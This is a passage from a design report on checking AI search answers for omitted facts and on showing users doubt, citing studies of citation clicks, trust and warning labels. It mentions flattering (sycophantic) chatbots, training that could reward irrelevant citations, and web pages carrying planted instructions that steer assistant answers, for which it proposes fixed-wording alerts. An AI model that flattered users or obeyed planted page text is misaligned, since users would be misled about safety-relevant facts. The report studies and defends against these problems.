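| | Single call | Fact-by-fact pipeline |
|---|---|---|
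| Detection rate | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Faulty answers flagged, out of 100 | 37 | 25 |
| Sound answers flagged, out of 900 | 56 | 24 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 50% |

These rates come from clinical notes with one planted omission each, so they are only illustrative for web answers. They are also uncertain. The single call raised seven false alarms on 112 clean notes, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 3% to 12%. The share of its flags that are correct would then range from 57% down to 25%.

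Both methods did better on omissions graded critical, with the single call catching 58.9% of them and the pipeline 39.7%. At those rates, about 51% of the single call's flags and about 62% of the pipeline's would be right.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common omissions are. If only 2 in 100 answers left out a vital fact, 11% of the single call's flags and 16% of the pipeline's would be correct. *HALLMARK* similarly concludes that checking references with language models is useful mainly where errors are common or a person reviews the flags.

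The absence of a flag provides little reassurance that an answer is complete. With the single call, 907 of the 1,000 answers would have no flag, and 63 of those (7%) would still omit a vital fact, compared with 10% of all answers before the check. A badge saying "checked for completeness" would therefore mislead users.

If half of the flags are wrong, refusing every flagged answer would withhold as many sound answers as faulty ones. Adding the missing fact does much less harm when the flag is wrong, because the user only reads something twice. This works only if the flag specifies the fact, as the pipeline's flags do. The pipeline flagged 45 real notes in which reviewers had confirmed an omission, and in 34 of them it identified the same fact as the reviewers, judging by a rough comparison of wording.

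### What readers do with citations

One in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, but recorded behaviour suggests that people check sources much less often. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed browsing by 900 US adults throughout March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, users clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without an Overview, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

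The 1% figure may be slightly low. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources in each Overview, and they collected the Overviews by repeating the searches in April, so some users may have seen different links. The study also can't show that the Overviews caused people to click less, although the difference remained after the researchers accounted for query length and form.

Checking an answer thoroughly can take many clicks. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews for medical questions, the Overviews with citations had an average of 8.5 sources each. The other 327, out of 3,481, had no citations.

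People checked citations more often in an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. The 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in its answers, which had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, and others saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Participants checked a citation in 9.8% of the answers that had any. This figure overstates how much they read, because moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking.

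The citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than when they were relevant. When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations. Checking therefore seems to remove the trust that random citations add, but few people check. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed AI Overviews to 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. References increased trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect varied by subject and wasn't statistically significant for a question about vaccines.

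*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two answers without knowing which models had written them. People tended to prefer the answer with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.29). These are correlations, but a developer who trains an assistant on such votes could reward irrelevant citations.

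Citations on the misleading supplement answer would probably make it more persuasive, and very few users would open them.

### Whether warnings change decisions

A warning can make people more sceptical, lead them to check the sources, or make them rely less on the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates these three effects in its review of earlier studies. A warning can make people more sceptical without leading them to check the sources or rely less on the answer.

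*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. A banner saying only that they were talking to an AI had no measurable effect on their opinion of the chatbot. Banners that disclosed the flattery made people rate the chatbot as less objective, but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. The warnings were about flattery, so a warning about missing evidence might work differently.

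Showing users signs of doubt doesn't necessarily lead them to check the sources either. Li and Aral highlighted parts of some answers to show how confident the model was. The highlighting lowered trust, but people also clicked less and spent less time on the answer. They conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but participants saw either low-confidence highlighting alone or both kinds together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of high confidence. In *MetaCues* (2026), prompts that encouraged 146 participants to think critically made no significant difference to how many sources they clicked.

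Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, varied the position of a disclaimer and found no significant effect on how much participants said it influenced them. Some read the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which made them trust the text more. The study is weak evidence because it had only 52 participants, and they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.1 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings can't mean much.

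None of these experiments tested telling readers that two named sources disagree. Such a statement may well have more effect than a general disclaimer because, unlike the disclaimer, it gives readers information to act on, but this hasn't been shown.

### Four ways to display doubt

**Linked passages.** A link can open the exact sentence that supports a claim, or the interface can print that sentence beside the claim. Printing it is better because people rarely click links. In the supplement X example, the printed passage might show how few participants the trial had. But like the citation scores, it can't show that the answer left out the bleeding warning.

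A list of **sources read but not used** would include the larger trial and the regulator's warning, and code can produce it even if every judge missed that the answer left them out. Few users would open the pages, so each entry needs a one-line summary, which a model should write from that page alone. The list should also name pages that the system withheld or failed to read. An important gap is that the list would omit the regulator's page if the answer had cited it for something other than the warning.

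**Stating a disagreement in the answer** lets the user see, without opening a source, that the regulator and the maker disagree. The statement should appear beside the claim it affects, or at the top if it concerns safety. This only works if a judge has detected the conflict.

**The system can alert the user that a page contained instructions.** In Search Engine World's earbud test, three assistants exposed the planted text to the user. Such an alert helps the user judge the maker's page, but it doesn't show what the answer left out. It could also distract the user, since most of the planted text found on the web is unrelated to steering answers. And if a stranger planted the text in a comment under the regulator's notice, an alert could discredit the notice. The alert should therefore state what the system did, for example that it rewrote the answer without the maker's page. Code should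 write the alert in fixed wording and leave out the planted text, so that the text doesn't enter the conversation again.

When sources disagree about something that could affect a user's safety, the main display should state the disagreement. The list of unused sources is the best backup because it doesn't depend on the same judge. For supplement X, the answer could begin: "The regulator warns that X raises the risk of bleeding in people who take blood thinners. The manufacturer says it is safe. A small trial found that X improves sleep, but a larger trial found no benefit." Each sentence would have its supporting passage beside it, and a list below the answer would show any pages the assistant read but didn't use.
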